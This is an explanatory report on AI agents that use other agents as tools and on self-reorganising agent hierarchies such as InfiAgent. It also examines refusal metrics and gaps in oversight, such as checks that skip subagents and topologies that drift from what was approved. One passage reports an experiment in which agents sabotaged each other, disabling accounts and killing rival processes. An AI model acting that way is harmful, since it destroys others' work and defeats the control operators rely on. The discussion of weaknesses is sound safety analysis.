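# AI agents that use other agents as tools, and the risks of hierarchies that reorganise themselves

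## What are agents, tools and agent hierarchies?

An AI agent is a language model (a program that takes in text and produces more text) that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete. Most actions use tools, such as a web search, a calculator or a command in a computer's terminal. A tool can also be another agent. An agent with a large task can pass parts of it to other agents, which can pass parts on in turn, forming a hierarchy with one agent at the top. Some hierarchies are now very large. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes one lead agent and 999 helpers that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours.

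Engineers design many agent hierarchies by hand, but some systems build their own and rearrange them by adding, removing or reconnecting agents in response to results.

### The agent loop and the tool call

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes each step of the loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A user types a request, say for a diagram in a project's documentation. The software around the model, called the harness, combines the request with standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a tool call. After a tool call, the harness performs the operation, appends the output to the prompt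 and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message instead of a tool call.

A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with stated inputs. The model needs a definition of each available tool, which gives the tool's name, a short description of what it does, and the inputs it accepts. Codex's basic tool, "shell", requires a command and accepts options such as a folder to work in and a time limit. To read a file, the model writes the name "shell", the command that displays the file, and the folder. The call carries an identifier, and the result is returned with the same one.

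The model requests an action by writing text in an agreed format, and ordinary software, the harness, carries out the request or refuses it. The harness also enforces most permissions and safety limits. It can hold a command until the user approves it, or run it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage. These protections may not cover every tool. In Codex, Bolin notes, the sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool, and external tools have to enforce their own limits. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The main product is often the set of files the agent has changed, and the closing message does little more than report that the work is finished.

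### Why context runs short

Context is the text available to a model at a given moment. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every model has a maximum, called the context window, which must hold both the input and the output. The loop fills this window quickly because the harness keeps appending results. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the hundredth run of the model starts with about 200,000, and the hundred runs together take roughly ten million tokens as input. Providers can reuse much of the computation from earlier runs, which reduces the cost but doesn't free space in the window.

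A model's performance declines before its context window is full. Anthropic reports that all models recall information less accurately as the number of tokens grows, though some decline more than others. This is partly because the standard design of language models relates every token to every other, so *n* tokens give *n*² pairs, and doubling the text quadruples the number of pairs. Training data also contains fewer long texts than short ones. The decline is gradual, with no fixed length at which a model stops working.

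One remedy is to replace the history with a summary when the window is nearly full. Another is to give part of the work to a second agent, which starts with an empty context of its own. The agent that delegates the work is the parent agent, and the one that does it and reports back is the subagent. According to Anthropic, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. This saving is a major reason to use hierarchies, but the parent agent works from the summary and can't consider anything the subagent left out.

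### Trees and DAGs

A graph can describe which agents can call which. Each agent is a node, and a link is an arrow from one node to another, meaning that the first agent may call the second or send it output. The nodes and links together form the system's topology. Fang, Peng and colleagues (2025) write in *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* that the topology determines how information flows and how the agents divide the work.

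For example, a system of four agents might organise conferences. A lead agent at the top receives the request and can call two planners, one for the venue and one for the programme. Both planners can call the same checker, which compares a draft with the budget and either accepts it or sends it back. The checker is a judge agent, meaning that it assesses other agents' output and so decides what the system accepts. A drawing of this system has four arrows, one from the lead agent to each planner and one from each planner to the checker. A parent agent's fan-out is the number of subagents it can call directly, which is two for the lead agent and one for each planner.

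In a tree, every node except the top one has exactly one arrow coming in, so only one path leads to it from the top. The checker has two arrows coming in, so the drawing is a directed acyclic graph (DAG) but not a tree. In a DAG, the links run one way and no path along them leads back to its starting point. Every tree is also a DAG. A graph is a DAG if its nodes can be written in a row so that every arrow points to the right. Here, the order lead agent, venue planner, programme planner, checker works. If the checker could also call the lead agent, no such order would exist, and calls could go round in a circle without end. The answer that a subagent returns is part of the call and does not count as an arrow, since otherwise every call would be a circle.

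A single checker shared by both planners is easier to maintain, but a mistake in its instructions affects both halves of the plan. If the log records only that the checker ran, a reader also can't tell which planner called it. With a separate checker for each planner, the system would have five agents and would be a tree again, and a mistake in the venue checker's instructions would affect only the venue.

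### Calling, handing over and working as peers

Agents can work together in different ways that look the same in a diagram of boxes and arrows. Hierarchies arise when one agent uses another as a tool. The second agent is wrapped as a callable function, so the first can give it a task and receive its answer. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a research assistant that calls a summariser. The summariser condenses a text and returns the result to the assistant, which still writes the reply to the user. Strands Agents' *Lesson 10*, a tutorial for a software kit for building agents, describes this arrangement as "a function call, not a handoff".

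In a handoff, one agent transfers control to another. OpenAI gives the example of a triage agent that passes a customer to a billing agent or a refund agent. The specialist then deals with the customer directly, and the triage agent has no further part in that branch of the work. The triage agent therefore can't check the specialist's answer and reject it before it reaches the customer, as a parent agent can when it calls a subagent.

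Agents can also work as peers, with none of them in charge. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a group of agents that research a question together. One reads academic papers, others read industry reports, patents and the news, and each writes its findings to a store that all of them can read. Findings don't have to pass through a coordinator, and the group carries on if one agent stops. But two agents may do the same work, or may respond to each other's notes indefinitely and keep adding to the bill, so developers have to build in a stopping rule.

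Real systems mix these forms. In the Fermat run that Martin describes, the lead agent's job was to split up the proof and assign the parts, as in a hierarchy, but the agents also claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database, much as peers would.

### What can change in a self-evolving system

Fang and colleagues observed in 2025 that most agent systems kept the structure their designers had given them. A self-evolving system uses its own experience to change its model, memory, tools or workflow, and so its later behaviour. It can have the same parts as an ordinary system. According to *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025), the difference is which of those parts the system can modify by itself.

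The division into four comes from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*:

- The **model** changes when it trains further on material that the system has generated itself.
- The **memory** changes when the system stores lessons from earlier tasks and puts them into the context of later ones.
- The **tools** change when an agent writes a small program for one task and keeps it for the next, or takes in code from a public collection.
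- The **workflow** is the order of steps and agents by which the system handles a task, often written as code. It changes when the system rearranges those steps and agents.

Other researchers make nearly the same distinctions, and *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (November 2026) still uses the same four headings.

Shao and colleagues also put the process into symbols. They write the system as θ = (M, mem, T, W), for model, memory, tools and workflow. Task number *i* leaves behind a trajectory τᵢ, the sequence of states and actions, and some feedback rᵢ, which may come from the environment or from the system's own assessment of its work. An update rule *f* then gives the next version of the system:

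θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

The designer looks for the rule *f* that maximises the sum of the utilities u(τᵢ, rᵢ) over all tasks, where *u* typically measures performance. The formula protects safety only if the designer includes safety in *u* or restricts what *f* may do. Fang and colleagues, by contrast, include "preserving safety" in their definition of a self-evolving agent, though this is better read as a goal than as a description, since they also say that current systems are far from safe and robust self-evolution.

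The focus here is the workflow, because it includes the topology. Restructuring means changing the topology by adding, removing, merging, splitting or reconnecting agents. For example, the conference system might merge its two planners into one, or let the venue planner report to the lead agent without calling the checker. Workflow and tools overlap because an agent can itself be a tool, so a system that writes a new tool containing an agent also adds a node to its topology.

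### Refusal rate and attack success rate

Much of the evidence on safety uses two percentages. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests in a test that the system declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests or attacks in a test that succeed. A safer system has a higher refusal rate and a lower attack success rate.

An agent's refusal rate and attack success rate need not add up to 100%, because an agent can also attempt a request and fail. In *RedCode*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested programming agents with requests to run risky code, and sorted the outcomes into rejection, execution failure and attack success. When the request was to delete an important system file, a script then checked whether the file was still in the sandbox. If an agent receives 100 risky requests, refuses 60, tries and fails at 15, and carries out 25, its refusal rate is 60% and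 its attack success rate is 25%.

If the system becomes capable enough to complete the 15 tasks it used to fail, its attack success rate rises to 40% while its refusal rate stays the same. A more capable agent can also be more cautious with one kind of request and more dangerous with another. Guo and colleagues found that agents with stronger models, such as GPT-4, could be more likely to refuse to run risky code, yet produced more effective malware when asked to write it.

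Refusal rates from different tests are not comparable. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed thirteen collections of requests for malicious code, which ranged from 100 to 12,662 requests and differed in what counted as malicious and in who or what judged the answers. Wording alone can also change the rate greatly. When the paper tested thirteen coding models, they refused to explain something harmful more often than they refused to write the program that would do it, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on the model. A refusal rate is therefore most informative when compared with another from the same test, such as the same system's rate before and after a change.

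### The approved arrangement and the running one

Any such figure describes a system as it was when tested. Shao and colleagues write that evaluations usually examine a "static snapshot", while risks in self-evolving systems can emerge over time.

A system that reorganises itself may end up running a different arrangement of agents from the one people tested and approved. Suppose the owners of the conference system test it with its four agents and four links, find the refusal rate acceptable and approve it. Over the following month, feedback shows that plans come out faster when the venue planner skips the checker, so the system removes the link between them. The model has not changed, and all four agents still have the instructions the owners read. But the owners measured the refusal rate on the old topology, and nobody has measured it on the new one.

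## How does one agent call another as a tool?

A parent agent calls a subagent with the same kind of structured request it would send to a calculator, but the harness responds by starting a second agent loop. Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework, a software kit for building agents, includes an example in which a user asks an assistant to book a flight to Paris and file the expense. The assistant has one subagent for travel and another for expenses.

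### One call from start to finish

A developer first registers each subagent as a tool, with the usual name, description and input format. The input is often a single piece of text. *Subagents*, a guide to the AG2 framework, describes a slightly more detailed format, in which an agent called "researcher" becomes a tool called "task_researcher" that requires an objective and accepts optional background.

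The assistant's model receives these definitions but not the subagents' instructions, so its choice of subagent depends heavily on the descriptions. Microsoft warns that a vague description can lead the model to call the wrong agent or none at all. But long descriptions take up space in the parent agent's context. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* says that Claude Code, a programming agent, warns users when their subagents' descriptions exceed 15,000 tokens in total. LangChain, which makes a framework of the same name, suggests giving a parent agent with more than ten subagents a separate tool for looking them up.

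In Microsoft's example, the model calls the travel agent with the text "Book a flight to Paris". The harness starts this subagent with a fresh context that contains its own instructions and the text, but not the assistant's conversation with the user. The subagent has its own tools, one to search for flights and one to book them, and it may run on a smaller and faster model than the assistant. It takes as many steps as it needs and ends with the message "Booked Flight AF123, $450", which the harness returns to the assistant as the result of the tool call.

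The assistant then calls the expense agent with "File expense for Flight AF123, $450". It has to include the flight number and price because the expense agent can't see the earlier call. OpenAI explains that in a handoff, by contrast, the new agent sees the whole previous conversation unless the developer filters it.

The code that wraps an agent as a tool is short. In outline, the travel agent's wrapper could look like this:

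```
function book_travel(task):
    instructions = "You book travel. Report the booking and its price."
    tools        = [search_flights, book_flight]
    model        = small_fast_model
    context      = [instructions, task]    # no parent conversation

    repeat at most 20 times:
        output = model(context, tools)
        if output is a final message:
            return output                  # all the parent receives
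        result = run(output.tool_call)
        append output and result to context

    return "Error: no answer after 20 steps"
```

A step limit, such as 20 steps, stops a subagent that would otherwise run indefinitely. OpenAI's *ツール*, the Japanese edition of the tools guide for its Agents SDK (software development kit), describes an option for setting such a limit. If a tool crashes, the SDK by default sends the model an error message, and the model can try again or continue without the result.

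LangChain reports that subagents often do the work but leave the results out of their final message, which is all the parent agent sees. It advises developers to remind subagents of this. Developers can also write code that chooses what to return. With OpenAI's SDK, for example, they can extract a block of data from the subagent's history and return that instead of the final message.

### Short context and hidden material

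In a hypothetical example, a parent agent has to compare five long reports and gives one to each of five subagents. Each subagent reads 20,000 tokens and returns a 500-token summary.

- The subagents read 5 × 20,000 = 100,000 tokens.
- The parent agent receives 5 × 500 = 2,500 tokens, or 2.5% of the material.

Summaries keep the calling agent's context short, which saves tokens each time the harness runs the model again. Over 20 more steps, the summaries add 20 × 2,500 = 50,000 tokens of input, whereas the full reports would have added two million. The system as a whole saves less because subagents still have to read the reports, and the saving isn't always worth the cost of running the subagents.

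The drawback is that the parent agent doesn't see 97.5% of the material. If a subagent skips an appendix or misreads a table, the parent may not be able to tell from the summary. A subagent may also leave out a figure that looks minor in its own report but contradicts a figure in another. Only the parent can compare the reports, but each subagent decides what to leave out without knowing what the others have read.

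Overlapping reports can help a parent agent catch errors, but some models use them better than others. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent that couldn't observe the situation directly made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take. It relied on four scripted sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Their reports overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict a true one, but nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the smaller Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

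In the invented example, only one subagent reads each report, so the parent agent can't catch a misreading by comparing two accounts of it. Giving each report to two subagents would allow that comparison but double the reading.

### What frameworks do by default

Frameworks use the same basic call but differ in the permissions and limits they place around it. The table compares six of them. The entries for Strands Agents come from its guide to agents as tools. Those for Spring AI, a Java framework, come from *Spring AI Agentic Patterns (Part 4)* (Tzolov, 2026).

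| Framework | What passes down by default | The subagent's tools | Pausing for human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | One piece of text | Those in its own definition | Possible for the call itself and for tools inside the subagent |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | The inputs stated in the call | Those in its own definition | Possible for any tool call |
| LangChain | The task | Its own, which may match the parent agent's | Possible inside the subagent |
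| Strands Agents | One piece of text | Those in its own definition | No default in the guide |
| AG2 | An objective, optional background and copies of some variables | Those in its own definition | Possible for the call itself |
| Spring AI | The task | All of the parent agent's, unless the developer lists some | No default in the guide |

Developers can give a subagent existing context instead of starting it fresh. LangChain can pass it the parent agent's full history, which helps when the subagent has to continue a half-finished job such as a code review. Strands Agents and AG2 can let a subagent remember its earlier calls. According to AG2, token use then grows with each call, so the developer loses some of the savings the subagent was meant to bring.

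An AG2 subagent inherits no tools, so if the developer forgets to list one it needs, it can't do its job and the mistake soon shows. In Spring AI, a subagent without a tool list can do everything its parent can, so nothing visibly fails if the developer forgets the list. Tzolov gives the example of a code reviewer that may read and search files but not edit them. Without the two lines that set those limits, it would inherit any editing tools its parent has.

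Some hosted services give subagents access to credentials and files as well as tools. In OpenAI's Agents API, subagents inherit the external tools that the developer has connected through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to tools) and the credentials for using them. They also share one set of files with the parent agent. Giving a subagent a separate context therefore doesn't isolate its actions. The subagent can overwrite a file that the parent needs without having seen the conversation in which the file came up.

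LangChain, AG2 and Spring AI all let a parent agent run several subagents at once. In AG2, the parent agent's model does this by requesting several calls in one response. The model therefore decides how many subagents start, and a developer who wants a cap has to write extra code. The parent agent normally waits for the answers, but all three frameworks can also run a subagent in the background while the parent does other work.

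A subagent can usually call other agents if its own tools include them. AG2 has no built-in guard against this for ordinary subagents, and its guide shows how an agent can call a fresh copy of itself. Spring AI doesn't let subagents start their own. OpenAI's Codex allows one layer of subagents below the main agent by default because, according to its guide *Subagents*, deeper nesting can turn a broad instruction into "repeated fan-out", with higher costs and less predictable behaviour. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes a trial feature for the GPT-5.6 models that has no fixed limit on the number of layers or the total number of subagents, but by default allows only three to be active at once.

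**Human approval.** A developer can require human approval for a tool, even one that belongs to a subagent. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, when the subagent tries to use that tool, the Agents SDK pauses the whole run and presents the request to the application that started it. The application can save the paused run and resume it once a person has decided. In Codex, if no one is available to answer, the action fails and the parent agent's workflow receives the error.

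Systems differ on whether subagents inherit permissions the user has already given. In AG2, if a user tells an agent that it may always perform some action, that permission doesn't extend to the agents it calls. Codex, by contrast, applies the user's current sandbox and approval choices to each new subagent, even if the subagent's own file sets different defaults.

Automatic checks can also miss subagents. In OpenAI's SDK, checks on an agent's input run only for the first agent in the chain, and checks on output run only for the agent that writes the final answer. If a developer adds an input check that blocks requests to cancel orders, it runs on the user's message but not on a cancellation request that the parent agent later sends to a subagent. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put checks next to the tool that carries out the action, in this case the one that cancels orders.

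### Why an agent is an unusual tool

Unlike a calculator, an agent may give different answers to the same request, fail to do what its description says, or change things outside its task.

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same task can produce a good summary on one run and a poor one on the next. But repeated calls aren't independent, since agents with the same model and similar contexts tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once to build a game together, 18 of them gave their copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Taking the majority answer from three copies of a subagent should therefore help against random mistakes, but much less against mistakes that the model tends to make.

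An agent's description may not match its behaviour. The developer writes a description for the parent agent to read and instructions for the subagent to follow, and the call includes no check that the two agree. The subagent can also change while its description stays the same. Anthropic notes that Claude Code detects an edited subagent file within seconds and uses the new version at the next call. In Codex, a user's custom agent replaces any built-in agent with the same name, so a call to "explorer" may run a different agent from the one OpenAI supplied. A self-evolving system may make such edits itself.

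Agents can also take actions, which makes failed calls harder to deal with. Suppose the travel agent books the flight but reaches its limit of 20 steps before it reports back. The wrapper returns an error, the parent agent tries again, and the user ends up with two tickets. Ordinary payment software has a similar problem, and engineers often give each payment an identifier so that the software can recognise a repeat. That is harder with an agent, because the subagent chooses its own actions and the parent agent has no record of which ones it took before it failed.

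Finally, an agent may misread a task that leaves out important details. Anthropic gives the example of "buy me new shoes", which implies a size, a budget and perhaps a date. An agent may take the words literally and buy shoes that don't fit. Delegation increases this risk because the parent agent rewrites the request, usually in fewer words. "Book a flight to Paris", for example, gives no date or price limit. If the user said earlier that she has to arrive by Monday noon, the subagent will know this only if the parent agent includes it in the call. A person would probably ask for the missing details, but most subagents can't ask the user directly unless the developer provides a way.

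### Tools and peers

Despite these problems, agents currently seem to work better as tools than as peers. Anthropic observed in August 2026 that agents can "work together efficiently" when they can treat each other as tool invocations, with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to treat each other as distinct, long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. This is a general observation. Anthropic's experiments show how peers fail, but Anthropic didn't run the same tasks with a parent agent and subagents for comparison.

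In one experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts all four shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also held facts the others lacked, and together these pointed to the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 voted for the right option in about 85% of 400 trials, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so these groups failed because they didn't combine what their members knew. A parent agent that relies on summaries could fail in the same way if its subagents leave out the decisive facts.

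Peers did worse still when their goals conflicted. Anthropic told three agents to convert the same program into three different languages, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, but most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. A single parent agent that assigned all three tasks would at least have had the contradictory instructions in its context.

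In one version of the game-building experiment, Anthropic made one agent the chief executive and had it assign work to the others. The games were as bad as those from groups without a leader. These agents still worked for hours on shared code, whereas a subagent called as a tool receives one task and returns one result. Limiting the exchange in this way may matter more than putting one agent in charge, though Anthropic didn't test the two separately.

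Peers can also do well when they don't depend on each other's work. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws while sharing a forum, and compared them with agents that each searched an assigned section alone. With the Mythos Preview model, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the sections assigned to the separate agents. Within those sections, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

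In newer products, the distinction between tools and peers is less clear. In OpenAI's Multi-agent feature, a subagent still receives a task and returns an answer, but it keeps its context afterwards, and other agents can send it messages, give it more work or interrupt it. A parent agent doesn't have to explain everything again in a second call, but the subagent becomes more like the peers that Anthropic found hard to coordinate.

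## How is a many-layered hierarchy of agents built?

A hierarchy gains a layer whenever a subagent gets subagents of its own. *InfiAgent* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built this way throughout. Its agents call one another as tools, the links between them form a DAG, and the design allows the system to rearrange the DAG as it gains experience. The researchers also used InfiAgent to make a research assistant called InfiHelper. They published some of its agents' instructions, which include many details missing from the equations.

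### Splitting a task

The top agent receives a task, picks suitable subagents and writes a subtask for each. A subagent that can't carry out its subtask directly splits it again and passes the pieces down. This continues to the bottom layer, where worker agents run code, search the web or edit files. The agents above them are planners, which divide up the work and merge the results. In symbols, an agent at level *l* replaces its task with *k* smaller ones for level *l* + 1:

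T⁽ˡ⁾ → {T₁⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾, T₂⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾, …, Tₖ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾}

In InfiHelper, for example, an "idea agent" designs a research project from a folder of methods taken from published papers. It calls one subagent once per file to generate new ideas from that method, then a second to compare the ideas and choose the best, and a third to turn the chosen idea into a plan. Lower in the hierarchy, a project planner divides a programming job into scripts and writes a design file for each, and a code builder turns one design at a time into a working script.

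### Fan-out and depth

InfiAgent limits each planner's fan-out, typically to five, so that no planner has to coordinate many others. The system grows by adding layers instead. If each planner has *b* subagents and there are *L* layers below the top agent, the number of workers is roughly:

N ≈ bᴸ

With a fan-out of 5 and a depth of 4, the layers below the top agent contain 5, 25, 125 and 625 agents. The bottom 625 are workers, and the 156 agents above them (1 + 5 + 25 + 125) are planners. A fifth layer would bring the number of workers to 3,125, but each planner would still have only five subagents to choose from.

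The limit also keeps contexts short. If each agent's definition takes 100 tokens, a planner with five subagents has 500 tokens of definitions in its context. A single agent with all 625 workers as tools would have 62,500, more than four times the total at which Claude Code warns its users.

The formula bᴸ gives the number of routes from the top of the hierarchy to the bottom. In a tree, this equals the number of workers, but in other DAGs planners can share workers, which makes bᴸ only an upper limit on the number of workers.

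Adding layers can lose important details, because planners rewrite the request as they pass it down. In the example, the request is rewritten four times before it reaches a worker. If each rewrite preserves every important detail 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all four do so only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Yu and colleagues don't report a test of a hierarchy this large. The sample instructions for InfiHelper cover three levels of agents and a judge agent.

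### The router and the shared files

A request in a deep hierarchy may have to pass through several planners before any work starts. InfiAgent therefore has a router that sends a user's query straight to a suitable agent. For instance, a request to repair one script could go directly to the code builder.

Yu and colleagues give no rule for how the router chooses, and choosing well may be hard. A router that can reach every agent needs some information about all of them, so it has to work with the same long list that the fan-out limit lets planners avoid. A skipped planner also can't detect when a request needs a second worker.

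Agents save their results as files in a shared workspace and send each other only two things, the file's address and a short description of it:

M = (address, description)

The idea agent's subagents, for example, return the path of a folder, which the idea agent passes to the next subagent. The idea agent can therefore open the full file, whereas a parent agent that receives only a summary cannot. But a description such as "all tests passed" gives it little reason to open the file.

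An agent's context contains its instructions, an index of the files, a list of active agents and a record of recent tool calls. The system compresses this record when it passes a set length. It also has to compress the index, which grows with every new file, and an agent may overlook a file whose description has become too vague.

InfiHelper uses instructions to stop agents from damaging each other's files. The code builder must check for an existing file with the same name before it writes a new one, and the judge agent is told only to read files. But the judge also has a tool for running code, which can change files, so the protection depends on the model following its instructions.

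### What a DAG guarantees

In a DAG, a chain of calls can't return to an agent that is already in it, so with *N* agents a chain has at most *N* − 1 calls. Two agents also can't pass the same task back and forth forever, or each wait for the other to finish. In InfiHelper, agents at every level can call the same judge agent, so the graph is not a tree. But the judge can't call other agents, so every chain that reaches it ends there.

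The DAG limits the length of a chain of calls but not the number of calls, so it doesn't ensure "predictable behavior and resource utilization", as Yu and colleagues claim it does. An agent's own loop can run indefinitely, and the agent can call the same subagent again in each round. InfiHelper's code builder, for example, has instructions to revise and rerun a failing script until it meets the requirements, with no fixed number of attempts.

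A step limit helps, but the total number of calls can still be large because the limits multiply across layers. If every planner in the four-layer example may make at most 20 calls, the top agent can make 20, the agents it calls can make 400 between them, and the workers can receive up to 20⁴ = 160,000.

A DAG also can't ensure that the subtasks add up to the task. The paper has an equation that seems to promise this, which says that the tasks at all levels, taken together, equal the original task T₀:

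T⁽⁰⁾ ∪ T⁽¹⁾ ∪ … ∪ T⁽ᴸ⁾ = T₀

But level 0 is the original task, so the equation holds even if the subtasks leave out half of the work. A useful condition would apply only to the bottom level. Even that would be hard to check, because tasks are pieces of text and the parts have to fit together. In the conference example, both planners could complete their subtasks and the conference would still fail if one booked the venue for Tuesday and the other scheduled the speakers for Wednesday.

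The guarantee covers only the calls that appear in the graph. The code builder can run shell commands, and according to *MLA V3*, the PyPI page for the group's released software, one such command starts any chosen agent, including the top one. A worker could in principle restart the whole hierarchy. Agents can also influence each other in a circle through the shared files, if one agent's file changes what a second agent writes and the first then reads the result. If the system restructures itself, a new link can create a cycle unless software checks for one.

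### Two audits and a quality score

InfiAgent has two kinds of audit. The execution-level audit checks each agent's output. The system-level audit reviews the run more broadly and summarises it, partly to save tokens. Yu and colleagues give few details of how this review works.

For the execution-level audit, the system keeps a quality score *Q* for each agent and updates it after each output:

Q′ = aQ + (1 − a)v

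Here *v* is the assessment of the latest output, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to the past. If *a* is 0.9, an agent with a score of 0.95 that fails three times in a row drops to 0.855, then 0.770, then 0.693. It still looks fairly reliable, and its score doesn't fall below 0.5 until the seventh consecutive failure.

With a lower *a*, the score reacts faster but is less stable. With *a* = 0.5, the same three failures would reduce the score to 0.12, but a good agent's score would fall to 0.475 after one unlucky failure. Yu and colleagues don't state the value of *a* or the score at which the system stops using an agent.

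The score also averages over different kinds of task, so it doesn't show whether an agent's failures are all of one kind. If an agent always fails at a kind of task that makes up a twentieth of its work and passes everything else, it will score around 0.95.

The usefulness of the score depends on *v*, and in InfiHelper the judge agent makes this assessment. Under its instructions, the judge must open the files that a result mentions, run the code where possible, and return "success" or "error". For programming tasks, all functions must exist and pass their tests. But correct file names and formats take priority over every other requirement, and the judge may not make checks that the user didn't ask for. An analysis could therefore easily pass if it runs without errors and saves its result in the right place, even if the number is wrong.

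The judge isn't instructed to look for harm either. If a worker refused a harmful subtask, the required file would be missing, so the judge would probably record a failure and the worker's score would fall.

### How the system is supposed to evolve

Yu and colleagues base their method of making changes on Git, a program for managing versions of code. Developers work on separate copies, called branches, and merge the changes they accept into a main branch. InfiAgent applies this idea at three levels.

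At the model level, several small models and a few larger ones attempt the same task in parallel. A judge model *J* assesses their contributions from time to time, and the system merges the ones it accepts into the main branch *B*:

B′ = merge(B, {Δmᵢ : J(Δmᵢ) = 1})

At the agent level, the main branch becomes training data. Each model *mᵢ* trains on the work that the judge accepted, including the work of its rivals:

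mᵢ′ = train(mᵢ, D(B))

At the topology level, branches that keep producing good results take over, and the system prunes the weaker ones. It can also merge agents with similar functions into one expert for a whole field. This is the actual restructuring, but Yu and colleagues give no equation for it. They write that the DAG can change in response to "performance patterns and new task requirements", but they don't specify how the system chooses or tests a change, or whether it can reverse one.

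The same judgement therefore affects the output, the training and eventually the topology. Suppose the models make 100 contributions, of which 80 are sound, and the judge accepts all 80 and half of the 20 bad ones. The main branch then contains 90 contributions, and one in nine is bad. The models train on these and may learn to make the kinds of mistake the judge misses. Because they all train on the same data, they may also become more alike, which would make running several in parallel less useful.

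### Results on five benchmarks

Yu and colleagues tested InfiAgent, with GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model from 2024) as the base model, on five collections of short problems. DROP asks questions that require reasoning about a passage of text. HumanEval and MBPP ask for short programs, and GSM8K and MATH contain school and competition mathematics. They mainly compared InfiAgent with ADAS, a program that searches for good agent designs.

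*AFlow* (2024), which introduced a rival search program, contains results on the same five benchmarks with the same model. The table combines both sets of results. Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to reason step by step before it answers. The voting version takes the most common of five such answers.

| Method | DROP | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
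| GPT-4o-mini alone | 68.3 | 87.0 | 71.8 | 92.7 | 48.6 | 73.68 |
| Chain-of-thought | 78.5 | 88.6 | 71.8 | 92.4 | 48.8 | 76.02 |
| Chain-of-thought with voting | 78.8 | 91.6 | 73.6 | 92.7 | 50.4 | 77.42 |
| ADAS | 76.6 | 82.4 | 53.4 | 90.8 | 35.4 | 67.72 |
| InfiAgent | 82.4 | 89.3 | 71.8 | 93.1 | 35.6 | 74.44 |
| *AFlow* | 80.6 | 94.7 | 83.4 | 93.5 | 56.2 | 81.68 |

The abstract of the InfiAgent paper reports 9.9% higher performance than ADAS. This is a relative figure, equal to a gain of 6.72 points over ADAS's score of 67.72. More than half of the gain comes from MBPP, where ADAS did very badly and InfiAgent scored the same as GPT-4o-mini alone.

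ADAS is also a weak baseline here, since its average is lower than that of the model alone. InfiAgent's average was less than one point above the model's and below that of plain chain-of-thought prompting, which needs no second agent. Its best result was on DROP, where it scored higher than every other method in the table, plausibly because splitting up a problem helps with questions that have several steps. On MATH it scored 13 points less than the model alone. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the tool-calling framework, which they think uses up capacity that the model needs for the mathematics. The MATH score doesn't fully explain the low average, since InfiAgent averaged 84.15 on the other four benchmarks, slightly below the 84.18 of chain-of-thought with voting.

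Even these comparisons are uncertain. The scores for ADAS and the prompting methods are identical to those in *AFlow*, so they probably come from that paper rather than new runs. *AFlow* used 1,000 questions from DROP and 617 of the hardest problems from MATH, and set aside a fifth of the data for tuning. Yu and colleagues don't say whether InfiAgent answered the same questions. If it answered the full MATH collection, which includes easier problems, its 35.6 is even weaker than it looks. They also leave AFlow's own scores out of their table, and those are higher than InfiAgent's on everything except DROP.

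None of these numbers isolates the effect of restructuring. That would take an ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a system and repeat the test. There isn't one in the main results or in the appendix, which consists of agent instructions and papers that InfiHelper wrote. Yu and colleagues also don't report how many agents worked on the benchmark problems, how many layers they formed, or whether the topology changed.

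The problems are also short enough for one model to answer in a single reply, so they leave little work for a deep hierarchy to divide. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) describes experiments in which one agent played all the roles of a multi-agent workflow in turn. It performed about as well as the separate agents and cost less. These experiments also mainly used GPT-4o-mini, and their benchmarks included the same five. The single agent kept the whole conversation in its context, which works for short problems but not for jobs that outgrow the context window. InfiAgent's separate contexts should matter most for those longer jobs.

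### The research assistant and its papers

InfiHelper is a better test of a long task, since it searches the literature, chooses an idea, runs experiments and writes a paper. Yu and colleagues report that InfiAgent generated InfiHelper's structure and that people then refined it, but they don't say how much was changed. We therefore can't tell from InfiHelper what the automatic process achieves alone.

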